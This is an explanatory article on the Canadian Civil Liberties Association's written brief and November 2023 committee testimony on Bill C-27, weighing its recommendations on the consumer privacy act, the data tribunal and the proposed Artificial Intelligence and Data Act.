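# The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's testimony on Bill C-27 before the House of Commons Industry Committee

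## What was Bill C-27, and how did the Canadian Civil Liberties Association take part in its study?

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) is an independent national rights organisation founded in 1964. It campaigns, does research and litigates on criminal justice, equality, privacy and constitutional freedoms. In the autumn of 2023, it asked a House of Commons committee to rewrite much of Bill C-27, a federal bill on privacy and artificial intelligence that never became law.

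François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced the bill on 16 June 2022 as the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. It contained three proposed acts:

- The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have set the rules for how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information.
- The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act (PIDPTA) would have created a tribunal to impose penalties under the CPPA and to hear appeals from decisions of the Privacy Commissioner, the independent officer of Parliament who investigates privacy complaints.
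- The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have been, as the Canadian Civil Liberties Association noted when it announced its brief, Canada's first private-sector law on AI. Michael Walsh, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, described its two main functions: to prohibit conduct with AI systems that may seriously harm people, and to set common requirements for trade in such systems across the country.

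Champagne's own department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), drafted AIDA and would have overseen it.

The CPPA was meant to replace Part 1 of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which Parliament passed in 2000. PIPEDA is based on consent. With listed exceptions, a business must tell people why it wants their personal information and get their agreement. John Lawford, who heads the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in November 2023 that a business must seek consent again if it changes its purpose, and that a customer can refuse for purely personal reasons, however reasonable other people might find the request (*Evidence*, 2023).

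Enforcement was the weaker part of PIPEDA. A customer can complain to the Privacy Commissioner, but the commissioner cannot fine the company. Lawford said that a major investigation takes about a year, and that anyone who then goes to the Federal Court has to prove the case again. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, told the same hearing that twenty years after PIPEDA came into force, barely more than half of the companies the commissioner's office had surveyed had a privacy policy or had even designated someone responsible for privacy. There was wide agreement that the law needed stronger enforcement, and even some of the bill's critics welcomed the penalties it proposed.

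Bill C-27 was the government's second attempt at this reform, and it would have been the first update of federal private-sector privacy law in more than two decades, according to DLA Piper's *Privacy update* (2023). The first attempt, Bill C-11 of 2020, contained earlier versions of the privacy act and the tribunal act. It died when the government called the 2021 election. In the 2023 debate on the new bill, which openparliament.ca (2023) reproduces, one opposition MP called it a "warmed-over version" of the old one, and warned listeners not to confuse that bill with another Bill C-11 then before Parliament. (Bill numbers start again with each session.)

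The AI act, AIDA, was new, though, so the two halves of Bill C-27 had very different histories. Iqwinder Gaheer, a Liberal member of the committee, defended the bill as the product of four years of consultation with companies, civil society and academics. CCLA accepted that the government had consulted civil society on the CPPA, but said the government had drafted AIDA with virtually no consultation. Much of the later argument over whether to amend or split the bill stems from this difference.

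### How the committee studied the bill

A Canadian government bill goes to committee after second reading, the stage at which the House debates and votes on its principle. Bill C-27 came up on six sitting days between 4 November 2022 and 24 April 2023, according to the legislative record in Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). On the last day, the House approved it in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and referred it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU). MPs voted separately on Part 3, the AI act, as the debates on openparliament.ca show.

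INDU took the bill up five months later, on 26 September 2023. Walsh described the procedure that month. Interested groups send written briefs to the clerk, who publishes them on the committee's website. The committee also invites witnesses to speak and answer questions. After the last witness, members go through the bill clause by clause, proposing amendments and voting, with departmental officials available to explain technical points. The committee then reports the bill back to the House. There is no deadline for any of these steps.

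Only committee members can move amendments, so a brief from a group like CCLA has an effect only if a member takes up its proposals. The committee also may not widen a bill's scope or alter the principle that the House approved at second reading. CCLA's request that a private-sector law cover the government as well conflicted with this rule.

At the hearing where CCLA spoke, the chair gave its witness five minutes for an opening statement. MPs then questioned the panel in turns, party by party. The first turn lasted six minutes and a later one two and a half, including answers. Because oral testimony is so short, an organisation has to put most of the detail of its case in its brief.

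### The written brief of September 2023

CCLA's brief, *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27* (Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv, 2023), is dated 12 September 2023, two weeks before the hearings began. Daniel Konikoff was interim director of CCLA's privacy, technology and surveillance program, Tashi Alford-Duguid was a staff lawyer, and Noa Mendelsohn Aviv was executive director and general counsel. They mainly objected that the bill weighed privacy against commercial interests and ranked it below them, and they made 23 recommendations.

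| Recommendations | Act | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CPPA | Privacy as a fundamental human right |
| 2–3 | CPPA | Definitions of personal and sensitive information |
| 4–6 | CPPA | The test for whether a business's purposes are appropriate |
| 7–9 | CPPA | Exceptions to consent, and the use of de-identified information |
| 10 | PIDPTA | The tribunal's independence, openness and appeals |
| 11 | AIDA | Privacy as a fundamental human right |
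| 12–14 | AIDA | Definitions of harm and biased output |
| 15–16 | AIDA | Key terms left to later regulations |
| 17–18 | AIDA | Independent oversight and assessment |
| 19 | AIDA | Transparency |
| 20–22 | AIDA | Coverage of national security and the public sector |
| 23 | AIDA | Periodic review by Parliament |

Nine recommendations concern the CPPA, one concerns the tribunal and thirteen concern AIDA. About eight pages cover AIDA and five cover the other two acts together. The count of recommendations slightly understates the tribunal's share, because Recommendation 10 combines changes to how members are appointed, when hearings may be private and whether anyone can appeal.

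The proposals also vary considerably in how much drafting they would have required of the committee. Some delete only a few words or a single paragraph, so a member could have moved them almost as written. Others, such as a tiered classification of AI systems on the European model, would have needed pages of new text that the brief does not supply. Recommendations 21 and 22, which would have extended AIDA to the public sector, probably faced the greatest risk of being ruled outside the bill's scope.

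CCLA attached to its brief a petition it had launched that July, "AI Regulation Needs to Put Human Rights First". The brief reports over 6,500 signatures. CCLA's announcement of the brief reported over 7,000, and by the November hearing Konikoff was citing more than 8,000. The brief offers the petition as evidence that the public, and not only advocacy groups, wanted stronger rules. This evidence is weak because people who sign an advocacy group's petition are not a representative sample of the public, but the numbers do show that CCLA could mobilize several thousand people over a technical bill.

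On 22 September the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised the brief in *Advocacy group critical of Bill C-27 in parliamentary testimony* (2023). The title is slightly misleading, because nobody from CCLA spoke to the committee about the bill until six weeks later.

CCLA also worked through coalitions, and belonged to the Right2YourFace Coalition, which campaigns on facial recognition. The coalition's *Joint letter on Bill C-27’s impact on oversight of facial recognition technology* (2023), an open letter to ministers copied to INDU's members, set out concerns about how the bill would affect control of that technology. Konikoff's predecessor at CCLA, Brenda McPhail, had already testified on facial recognition to the Commons ethics and privacy committee in March 2022 (*Oral Submission to the Standing Committee*, 2022).

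### The hearing of 2 November 2023

Konikoff spoke for CCLA at INDU's meeting 94, on the afternoon of Thursday 2 November 2023. It was the eighth meeting on the bill. Joël Lightbound, a Liberal MP, was in the chair, and six organisations shared the two hours. Besides CCLA, Lawford's consumer group and Polsky's privacy council, the committee heard from:

- Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition concerned with national security and anti-terrorism laws
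- Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia, which campaigns for an open internet free of surveillance
- Sam Andrey of the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University

Lawford brought a colleague, the staff lawyer Yuka Sai.

The panel agreed that the bill was bad but disagreed about what to do with it. Lawford wanted the committee to reject all of it, because he thought consumers were better off under PIPEDA. McSorley wanted AIDA withdrawn. Hatfield wanted it separated from the privacy reform and sent out for a full public consultation, while Andrey brought amendments in case it went ahead. Konikoff wanted to amend the CPPA rather than abandon it, and he said that AIDA needed "fundamental rethinking" if Parliament was not going to scrap it, reset it or split it off.

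From the 23 recommendations he picked three priorities:

1. The bill should recognise privacy as a human right in both the CPPA and AIDA, and should protect equality rights against biased algorithms.
2. It should define sensitive information, and should say expressly that biometric data, such as the facial measurements used in facial recognition, falls within the definition.
3. It should cut back the exceptions to consent in section 18 of the CPPA.

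He had presented the same three at a press conference that coalition members held that day. Khan (2023) covered the press conference for the legal news service Law360 Canada in *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation*.

More than half of CCLA's written recommendations dealt with AIDA, but two of its three oral priorities were mainly about the CPPA. CCLA asked for new wording in both acts only under the first priority. Near the end, Konikoff mentioned AIDA's narrow idea of harm, its weak transparency rules and its exclusion of national security bodies in a single sentence, and offered to expand on them if members asked.

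Committee members mostly asked about matters outside Konikoff's list. Rick Perkins, a Conservative, asked how the purpose clause should rank privacy against business needs. Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal, raised consent fatigue (the tendency of people to click through requests they have not read) and asked how long starting over on AIDA would take. Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay of the Bloc Québécois came closest to the list with questions about challenging automated decisions, and Gaheer asked how Konikoff would set up the tribunal. Nobody asked about the definition of harm or the national security exclusion. Konikoff declined to offer a plan for the timeline or the tribunal's design, saying in effect that his job was to point out the problems. That is a fair description of an advocate's role, but it left members with little beyond the brief on either point.

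Ryan Williams, another Conservative, asked each witness to rate AIDA from one to ten. Konikoff first said "south of five", but changed his answer to two after McSorley gave that score. No one's final score was above three, apart from Hatfield's joking range of "between a three and an undeciphered symbol". Low scores were likely because the panel included no one from industry or the department. Bernard Généreux, also a Conservative, said he had not heard anyone speak well of the bill at the earlier meetings either, though he spoke as an opposition member.

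INDU heard witnesses until 14 February 2024, but CCLA is not known to have appeared again. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) for 31 January and 5, 7 and 14 February do not list it as a witness. They list three academics on 31 January; four witnesses from universities and AI research institutes on 5 February, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft on 7 February; and, at the last hearing on 14 February, two researchers and Jim Balsillie of the Centre for Digital Rights, who had already testified in October.

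The committee agreed at that last hearing to accept briefs until 1 March and members' amendments until 14 March. No further CCLA brief from those final weeks has been found, so its submissions to the study appear to consist of the September document and Konikoff's testimony. Members were due to begin clause-by-clause review on 8 April 2024.

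## What did the association want changed in the privacy and tribunal acts?

Most of CCLA's first ten recommendations aimed to stop businesses from deciding for themselves when their own interests justify using someone's personal information. Several would have helped do that, but others were based on a misreading of the bill, and one would probably have weakened the bill's protection.

### Privacy as a fundamental right

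In the first-reading text of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), the CPPA's purpose clause, section 5, required the act's rules to recognise both people's "right of privacy" over their personal information and organisations' need to handle that information for reasonable purposes. In Recommendation 1, the association asked for privacy to be called a fundamental human right in that clause and in the bill's preamble. Konikoff and colleagues argued that the Supreme Court already gives privacy quasi-constitutional status, as a precondition for other Charter rights, and that companies have far more control over personal information than the people it describes.

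The association also wrote, incorrectly, that the right to privacy appeared only in the preamble and not in the CPPA itself. Section 5, the act's purpose clause, mentions the right, but it didn't call it "fundamental" or indicate whether it should prevail over competing interests. A purpose clause forbids nothing on its own, but courts and the Privacy Commissioner would have used it to interpret the rest of the act, so establishing which interest prevails mattered more than adding the word "fundamental". The government's *Proposed Amendments to Bill C-27* (2023) later added the word but still didn't establish which interest prevails.

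Jim Balsillie of the Centre for Digital Rights had raised this point two days before Konikoff spoke, saying that a fundamental right should not be balanced against anything. He agreed with Rick Perkins that section 5 should place it above corporate interests (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *INDU Committee Meeting*, 2023). When Perkins asked Konikoff a similar question, Konikoff said he would need time to review the wording and that his main complaint was the right's absence from AIDA. CCLA's brief had objected to the "balance" in the CPPA, so he missed a chance to say what wording would remove it.

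### Sensitive information and biometric data

The CPPA defined personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". Recommendation 2 would have added examples from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, such as names, ID numbers, location data and online identifiers. These already fit that definition when they relate to an identifiable person, so the list would mainly have clarified the act.

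Recommendation 3 was more important. Under the CPPA, the sensitivity of information affected how well a business had to protect it, how long it could keep it, and whether it could infer consent from the circumstances instead of asking. Yet the bill never defined the term. It settled only one case, in section 2(2), which treated all personal information about minors as sensitive. Konikoff and colleagues proposed a fixed list: health, financial, genetic and biometric data, racial and ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. (They credited the whole list to the GDPR, although financial data is not one of the GDPR's special categories.)

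Konikoff accepted at the hearing that sensitivity often depends on context, but said that some information always carries serious risks, and singled out biometric data. CCLA had signed a fuller version of this argument the day before, in the Right2YourFace Coalition's letter of 1 November 2023, published online as *Canada's Legislation on Facial Recognition Tech is Dangerous*. The letter described faces, fingerprints and voices as core to a person's identity, and added that facial recognition is less accurate for racialised people, children, older people, LGBTQ+ people and disabled people. It also explained that weak rules on collection would have carried over into AI, because the CPPA would have governed how companies gather facial images and AIDA the systems they build with them.

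Fixed categories can have side effects. The Canadian Marketing Association, which represents about 450 businesses, charities and public bodies, complained that the rule on minors would push companies to collect every customer's birth date to identify minors. Its *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2023) gives the example of a pizza delivery business, which has no other reason to ask. That objection hardly applies to biometric data, since a company that scans faces knows it is collecting such data.

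Defining sensitive information would still have done less than CCLA suggested. Its brief cites Clearview AI, which scraped three billion facial images from social networks, and Cadillac Fairview, which collected five million images of shoppers without their consent. But the brief also calls Clearview's collection unlawful, even though PIPEDA does not define sensitive information either. The main benefit of a definition would have been to let companies know in advance which information counted as sensitive. A shop could still have claimed an exception to consent for facial recognition, because the exceptions CCLA most disliked contained no separate rule for sensitive data.

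### The test of appropriate purposes

Under section 12(1), a business could handle personal information only in ways and for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Section 12(2) listed five factors for judging this:

- (a) the sensitivity of the information
- (b) whether the purposes represent legitimate business needs
- (c) how effectively the collection, use or disclosure meets those needs
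- (d) whether less intrusive means exist "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits"
- (e) whether the person's loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits, given what the business has done to limit the impact

Recommendations 4 to 6 would have deleted (b), (c) and (e), and removed the quoted words from (d).

The test in section 12 applied "whether or not consent is required", so a business that had obtained consent or qualified for an exception still had to pass it. Konikoff and colleagues misread the section as a set of consent exemptions, and feared that a business could avoid asking for consent by citing a "legitimate business need". The Right2YourFace Coalition made the same mistake in its letter.

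Business groups correctly read the section as a limit on what they could do. The Canadian Marketing Association argued that the bill's new exceptions were no reason for fear because the reasonable-person test had guarded against abuse of the consent rules for more than twenty years. In *Canada's federal privacy reform* (2023), written for the law firm Dentons, Kirsten Thompson and Jen Rees-Jones objected to the government's proposal to extend the section, calling it a "problematic broadening" that would add to businesses' risk.

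This makes Recommendation 6, the deletion of factor (e), hard to defend. CCLA objected that the factor left a business to judge whether its own benefits justified the loss of privacy. The business would have made the first assessment, but the Privacy Commissioner could have investigated a complaint and ordered the business to stop. Factor (e) was also the only one that compared what the person lost with what anyone gained. A company might, for example, track customers' movements for a trivial purpose that no less intrusive method could achieve. With CCLA's amendments, the listed factors would have covered only the sensitivity of the data and the lack of an alternative. The general test in section 12(1) would have remained, but the company could have argued that Parliament had dropped proportionality on purpose. Rewording the factor, for example to specify whose benefits count, would have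 been safer.

Recommendation 5 was better targeted. An office building could use a guard at the door instead of face scans, but a guard costs more. CCLA's wording would have counted the availability of that alternative against the building's owner despite the extra cost, whereas the government's wording would not have.

### When could a business act without consent?

Section 15 kept consent as the general rule, according to the Library of Parliament's summary of the bill. Section 18 created two exceptions that allowed a business to collect or use personal information, but not disclose it to others, without the person's knowledge or consent.

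The first exception was for "business activities". A business could rely on it if it met three conditions:

1. The activity was on a list. It had to be necessary for a product or service the person had requested, for information or network security, or for the safety of a product or service. The list ended with "any other prescribed activity", meaning anything the government later added by regulation.
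2. A reasonable person would expect the collection or use for that activity.
3. The purpose was not to influence the person's behaviour or decisions.

The second, in section 18(3), was the legitimate interest exception, which did not list specific activities. The business needed a legitimate interest that outweighed any potential adverse effect on the person, and the second and third conditions above also applied. Before relying on the exception, the business had to identify the likely adverse effects and take reasonable measures to reduce them. It also had to record this assessment and give the Privacy Commissioner a copy on request.

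Konikoff and colleagues contrasted two uses of data: people understand why a shop needs an address to ship a product, but not how it builds customer profiles for advertising. Section 18 would have treated these uses differently. Suppose that a customer orders a lamp online and types in an address:

| What the shop does with the address | Rule | Consent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Prints it on the parcel | Section 18(2)(a): necessary for a requested product | No |
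| Gives it to a courier working for the shop | Section 19: transfer to a service provider | No |
| Counts orders by district to choose a site for a depot | Section 18(3), after a recorded assessment | Probably not |
| Combines it with past purchases to build an advertising profile | Section 18(3)(b): the purpose is to influence the customer | Yes |
| Sells the profile to another company | Section 18 does not cover disclosure | Yes |

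All five uses would also have had to pass the section 12 test.

The bill as drafted therefore required consent for the advertising profile that worried CCLA. CCLA's brief quotes section 18(3) without its last two conditions and never discusses the ban on influence. The Canadian Marketing Association feared that the ban would also catch preparatory work, such as a restaurant noting a customer's favourite wine to offer it next time. It proposed limiting the ban to cases where a business uses information "to interact directly with the individual" to influence them. With that change, the shop could have built its profile without consent and needed it only to send the customer an offer. CCLA would have done well to defend the original wording.

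Iqwinder Gaheer did defend it at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's hearing of 2 November, telling John Lawford of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre that the conditions were a clear safeguard against businesses using information against people. Lawford replied that a coffee chain tracking its customers would call a coupon for a new latte a benefit. A coupon is plainly meant to influence a purchase, so that example supports Gaheer's point more than Lawford's. But Lawford also pointed out that the reasonable-person condition is an objective standard. A customer who personally found the tracking creepy would have lost their right under PIPEDA to refuse it.

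The conditions also had a practical problem, because a business could act without the person's knowledge and had to show its assessment only to the commissioner, and only on request. As Sharon Polsky told the hearing, individuals would have had to find out about the practice and challenge it themselves. CCLA's fear that companies would judge their own case was therefore reasonable, even though its account of the section was incomplete.

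### Should Parliament have cut the exceptions?

One of the two cuts CCLA proposed, Recommendation 7, would have deleted "any other prescribed activity" from the list, because the phrase would have let the government add activities without returning to Parliament. Tony Van Bynen told Konikoff that the Privacy Commissioner preferred narrower wording, under which any activity added later would have to be necessary for a specific purpose. Konikoff accepted either solution, as long as it removed the broad catch-all. The concession was sensible because the commissioner's version dealt with most of the problem and was probably easier for government members to support.

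Recommendation 8, to delete the legitimate interest exception, faced much more opposition. The lawyer Éloïse Gratton, who leads the privacy practice at Borden Ladner Gervais, wanted to widen the exception. She and two associates, Nagy and Du Perron, wrote the brief *C-27: Strengthening privacy while fostering innovation* (2023) in a personal capacity. The brief argues that people now receive far more information about data practices than they can take in, so a system of notices and choices no longer gives them real control.

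Gratton and colleagues also showed that the exception was narrower than its European counterpart. Under the GDPR, legitimate interest is a legal basis equal to consent, whereas Canadian courts tend to interpret exceptions to consent narrowly. The GDPR version can cover disclosure to third parties, and it weighs the business's interest against people's rights and freedoms, while the Canadian test weighed it against "any potential adverse effect". They added that an innovative company may struggle to meet the reasonable-person condition because people may not yet have settled expectations about a new technology.

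This comparison is awkward for CCLA, whose brief elsewhere treats European law as its model. Deleting section 18(3) would have made Canada stricter than Europe on this point, and the brief does not explain why it should be. Lawford offered an explanation at the hearing, saying that Canada was importing the European exception without the fundamental right to privacy that restrains it in Europe. By that reasoning, the case for Recommendation 8 depended partly on whether Parliament adopted Recommendation 1 and how strongly it was worded.

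The legitimate interest exception would have let a business use a person's data despite some harm to that person, as long as the business showed that its interest outweighed the harm. Perkins was right on 31 October that the exception allowed some harmful uses, but he overstated it when he suggested that a corporation could use data as it wished. CCLA objected that the bill did not define "legitimate interest" and that a company might take it to mean maximising profit.

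The Public Interest Advocacy Centre wanted to delete all of section 18. Lawford said that businesses were functioning well under PIPEDA and that he knew of no innovation the existing law was stifling. Without section 18, a shop could still have delivered a lamp, because it could have inferred consent from the customer's order. Deleting the section would have caused more difficulty for uses such as network security, where asking everyone for consent is less practical. CCLA took a more moderate position and would have kept the exceptions for requested products, security and safety.

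#### Consent fatigue

The main argument for any exception was consent fatigue. The Canadian Marketing Association cited a finding that 72 per cent of consumers were annoyed by how often they had to accept cookies. That shows people dislike the requests, but not that they would rather companies used their data without asking.

Van Bynen asked Konikoff how he would deal with consent fatigue. Konikoff answered that he did not think people could be fatigued of consent, which did not help members who could see that most users click through consent requests. When the chair, Joël Lightbound, returned to the subject later, Konikoff suggested that companies write more readable policies, and mentioned work by Jonathan Obar of York University on putting them in the language of an app's users, including memes. Matthew Hatfield proposed a simple dashboard where people could change their choices after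 using a service. Yuka Sai, Lawford's colleague, objected to the idea of consent fatigue, which she said industry was using to pare down consent.

Lightbound thought consent was overrated online because users have so little bargaining power. He compared the legislator's role to landlord and tenant law, which fixes fair terms in advance. CCLA describes the same imbalance in its brief but mostly asks for more consent. If people cannot realistically read or refuse the terms, they need limits that apply regardless of what they have clicked. Section 12 was the CPPA's main limit of that kind, which is another reason to regret CCLA's attempt to remove its proportionality factor.

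### De-identified information

The bill defined de-identifying information as altering it so that it no longer directly identified anyone, "though a risk of the individual being identified remains". Section 75 prohibited businesses from using de-identified information to identify people again. It allowed five specific exceptions, including tests of security safeguards, and a sixth for "any other prescribed circumstance". In Recommendation 9, the association proposed deleting the sixth.

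This paragraph would have let the government add new circumstances in which a business could re-identify people. Konikoff and colleagues presented it as a loose permission to use de-identified data, which is less worrying. The paragraph was also hardly necessary, because section 75(e) already allowed the Privacy Commissioner to authorise further purposes. CCLA therefore had a stronger case for its recommendation than the one it made.

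CCLA proposed no changes to the other sections, which allowed de-identified data to be used without consent. Section 21 covered a company's internal research, and section 39 covered disclosure to public bodies for "socially beneficial" purposes. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre criticised this part of the bill more thoroughly. Lawford warned that companies could still use de-identified data to profile people and then market to them or deny them services. Sai said that section 39 would create a pipeline of data from industry to government that consumers would not know to question.

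### The tribunal

Recommendation 10 called for three changes to the proposed tribunal. The Minister of Industry would have recommended its members, and Konikoff and colleagues wanted to remove that role, though they did not say who should recommend members instead. The tribunal could also have held hearings in private when it judged that a public one was not in the public interest. They wanted it to need a judge's order before it could keep a ruling confidential. Finally, nobody could have appealed the tribunal's decisions, and they wanted to allow appeals to a court.

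At the committee's November hearing, Gaheer raised with Konikoff an argument from an earlier witness, the law professor Michael Geist, that a "properly constituted" tribunal could speed up decisions and improve access to justice. Gaheer added that the tribunal would have at least three experts in privacy law, a requirement that the law firm Lerners also noted in its summary of the act. Asked whether CCLA supported the tribunal at all, Konikoff said that the question was "contested" and returned to the minister's influence over appointments. Requiring expertise does not resolve that objection, since a minister who promotes the data economy could choose experts who share that outlook.

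Lawford opposed the tribunal however its members were chosen. He expected companies to challenge every unfavourable decision by the Privacy Commissioner, which he thought would add one to two years, and said class actions would have to wait until the proceedings ended. His colleague Sai said the commissioner should issue orders and penalties directly, with appeals to the Federal Court. Brian Masse, the New Democrat on the committee, said he knew of no other country with a privacy tribunal. But another witness said a similar arrangement works in the United Kingdom, and advised Parliament to make the tribunal independent and politically neutral if it created one.

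CCLA's demand for appeals conflicted with Lawford's concern about delay. If the committee had kept the tribunal and added a further appeal, a case could have gone from the commissioner to the tribunal and then to a court. Companies can afford that more easily than the people who complain about them. Even with the bar on appeals, a court can generally still review whether a tribunal's decision was lawful and reasonable, though it does not decide the case afresh. CCLA's proposal on private hearings was also incomplete, because CCLA did not ask the committee to change section 91(4) of the CPPA, which would have allowed the Privacy Commissioner to hold all or part of an inquiry in private.

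## Why did the association say the AI act failed to protect rights?

Konikoff and colleagues thought that the government had designed AIDA around commercial interests and that the act would protect people only from damage that is easy to measure. They grouped their objections under harm, regulations and gaps.

AIDA would have required anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran an AI system in interprovincial or international trade to assess whether it was a high-impact system. If it was, they would have had to identify and mitigate the risks of "harm or biased output", check that their measures worked, publish a description of the system, and tell the minister if it caused or was likely to cause material harm. How much the act would have protected people's rights therefore depended on what "harm", "biased output" and "high-impact system" meant.

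### Harm to privacy and to groups

Konikoff and colleagues drew on the law professor Margot Kaminski, who argues that laws built around risk tend to neglect harms that are hard to quantify, such as loss of dignity or autonomy. Recommendation 11 would have named privacy as a fundamental human right in AIDA's purpose clause. Recommendation 12 would have widened the definition of "harm" to cover "material or immaterial" harm, including threats to privacy, dignity and autonomy.

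One of the brief's two main examples is Cadillac Fairview, which in 2018 ran small cameras inside the digital directories at 12 Canadian malls. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), software briefly captured an image of each face in view, converted it into a numerical representation and estimated the person's age range and gender. The company said it kept none of the representations, but investigators found about 5 million of them on a supplier's decommissioned server, with no apparent reason for keeping them. The brief calls them photos, and the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers’ Images* also refers to images. The company had no valid consent, but the investigators saw no evidence that it had used the data to identify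 anyone.

The definition of harm in the House of Commons of Canada's first-reading text had three parts, and the shoppers fit none of them well:

| AIDA's wording | Did the shoppers suffer it? |
|---|---|
| "physical or psychological harm to an individual" | Nobody was injured. Some people may have felt distress when they learned of the cameras, but most probably never knew. |
| "damage to an individual's property" | No. Scanning a face damages nothing the shopper owns. |
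| "economic loss to an individual" | No. Nobody is known to have lost money. |

Estimating someone's age and gender would not have been biased output either, unless the company then treated that person worse because of it, so CCLA had picked a good example. If "harm" had included immaterial harm, secretly capturing a shopper's face would have counted without evidence that the shopper was distressed.

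The commissioners found that Cadillac Fairview had broken existing privacy law, but AIDA could have added to that law in two ways. First, it required companies to look for risks themselves, whereas this case came to light after somebody posted a photo on Reddit of a directory screen displaying the word "FaceEncoder". Second, AIDA's duties extended to suppliers, so it could have covered Mappedin, the company that installed the software, as well as the mall owner. The commissioners drew no conclusions about Mappedin's legal obligations. Both advantages depended on the system counting as high-impact, and the brief mentions neither.

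Its other example is Clearview AI. Police forces across Canada used the company's database of scraped face images. Most people in that database would also have struggled to show a physical, psychological or financial injury.

Konikoff and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that AIDA's substance contained nothing on privacy. They overlooked section 38, which made it an offence for a person to build or use an AI system with personal information they knew or believed came from a crime. Section 38 would not have helped the shoppers, though, because collecting personal information without consent is not in itself an offence under PIPEDA. The European Union's AI Act was also a less exact model than they implied. The phrase "material or immaterial" comes from its introductory recitals, and the Act has no definition of harm for Canada to align with.

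#### Group harm

Recommendation 13 would have broadened the definition of harm to include harm to groups. Sam Andrey of the Dais told the committee that harm to one person can be difficult to prove and may only show up across a population. He added that the bill's definition would miss election interference, environmental damage and collective harm to children. In *Submissions on Bill C-27*, Bailey, Burkell and McPhail, who was on leave from CCLA at the time, explain how data can harm people who never shared any. When enough people agree to share their data, a company can draw conclusions about everyone of the same race or gender, or about a new group that an algorithm has put together. LEAF, the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, also wanted broader definitions of harm and biased output, and a witness called that change the most urgent in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca.

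AIDA's gap in protection against discrimination was smaller than CCLA suggested. The act would have required companies to assess risks, and a company can do that by comparing error rates between groups even if the law defines bias in relation to an individual. Election interference is a better example of a harm that AIDA would not have covered.

CCLA also asked for biased output to count as a harm in itself. The duty to mitigate risks already covered both harm and biased output, but the minister could order a company to stop using a system only if there was "a serious risk of imminent harm", and that power did not mention bias. Bailey and colleagues describe a First Nations man whom a Canadian Tire store's facial recognition system wrongly flagged as a shoplifter. Unless such errors also threatened psychological harm or financial loss, the minister could not have used the power to shut the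 system down. CCLA's amendment would have fixed that, although the brief does not make this argument.

### Can biased output be justified?

AIDA defined biased output as output that "adversely differentiates, directly or indirectly and without justification" on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race, sex, age or disability. Konikoff and colleagues argued that bias against a member of an equity-seeking group could never be justified. They recommended deleting "without justification" (Recommendation 14) and section 36(a), which let the cabinet decide by regulation what counted as a justification (Recommendation 16).

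Canadian human rights law allows some differences in treatment, however. Under the Canadian Human Rights Act, an employer can defend such treatment by showing a genuine job requirement, and a service provider by showing a "bona fide justification", if accommodating the person would cause undue hardship. For example, a railway can refuse to hire a train driver who cannot see the signals, even though the refusal disadvantages someone because of a disability.

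Suppose the railway used an AI system to screen applicants' eyesight. Under CCLA's amendment, every rejection for poor eyesight would have been biased output. AIDA did not ban biased output, so the railway could have kept the system. But if the system was high-impact, the railway would have had to mitigate a result that human rights law allows, and it is unclear what that would have meant in practice. The amendment would not have affected programs that help disadvantaged groups, because a separate sentence in the definition already excluded them.

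CCLA had a better case against section 36(a). Courts and tribunals have developed the human rights tests over decades, and the cabinet could have set a looser test of justification for AI without going back to Parliament. Deleting section 36(a) might not have prevented this, because section 36 also gave the cabinet a general power to make regulations and listed justification only as an example. Parliament could have kept "without justification" and tied it to the tests in the Canadian Human Rights Act, which would have addressed CCLA's main concern without treating lawful decisions as bias.

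### Key terms left to regulations

AIDA defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria "established in regulations", but no regulations existed. Konikoff and colleagues asked whether the term meant the systems that do the most harm, affect the most people or have the most business users. They could have made a stronger criticism, because until the cabinet set the criteria, no system would have qualified and the act's main duties would have applied to nobody.

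The lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) had similarly complained in January 2023 that AIDA left all obligations on AI systems to future regulations. The law professor Teresa Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, lists what the cabinet would have decided: how companies assess their systems, what they do to reduce harm, what counts as material harm, who is qualified to audit them and which violations lead to penalties.

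In a statement to *The Hill Times*, quoted in the brief, Champagne's office said the bill offered "a flexible framework" for standards and regulations that could evolve with the technology. Konikoff and colleagues replied that legislators and civil society have far less chance to scrutinise regulations than a bill. Scassa also doubted the government's idea of "agile" law. In her view, agility comes from regulators who can learn and respond quickly, not from simply moving rules out of the statute.

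The government had a point about flexibility. Konikoff and colleagues observed that generative AI had emerged since the bill's introduction, and a fixed list of high-impact systems from June 2022 might well have missed it. The Dais' *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* offered a compromise in which the act would set out the factors for deciding which systems are high-impact and name a minimum set, and the government could add others by regulation. Champagne later proposed his own list.

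CCLA's Recommendation 15 followed the EU's draft AI Act instead. As the brief describes it, the draft:

- prohibited systems with "unacceptable" risk, such as social scoring
- required high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment
- imposed transparency duties on limited-risk systems
- left minimal-risk systems without restrictions

The recommendation was carelessly worded. It asked for a category of "low high-impact systems" that the brief never explains. But a tiered law would have been much clearer than AIDA about which uses of AI it covered.

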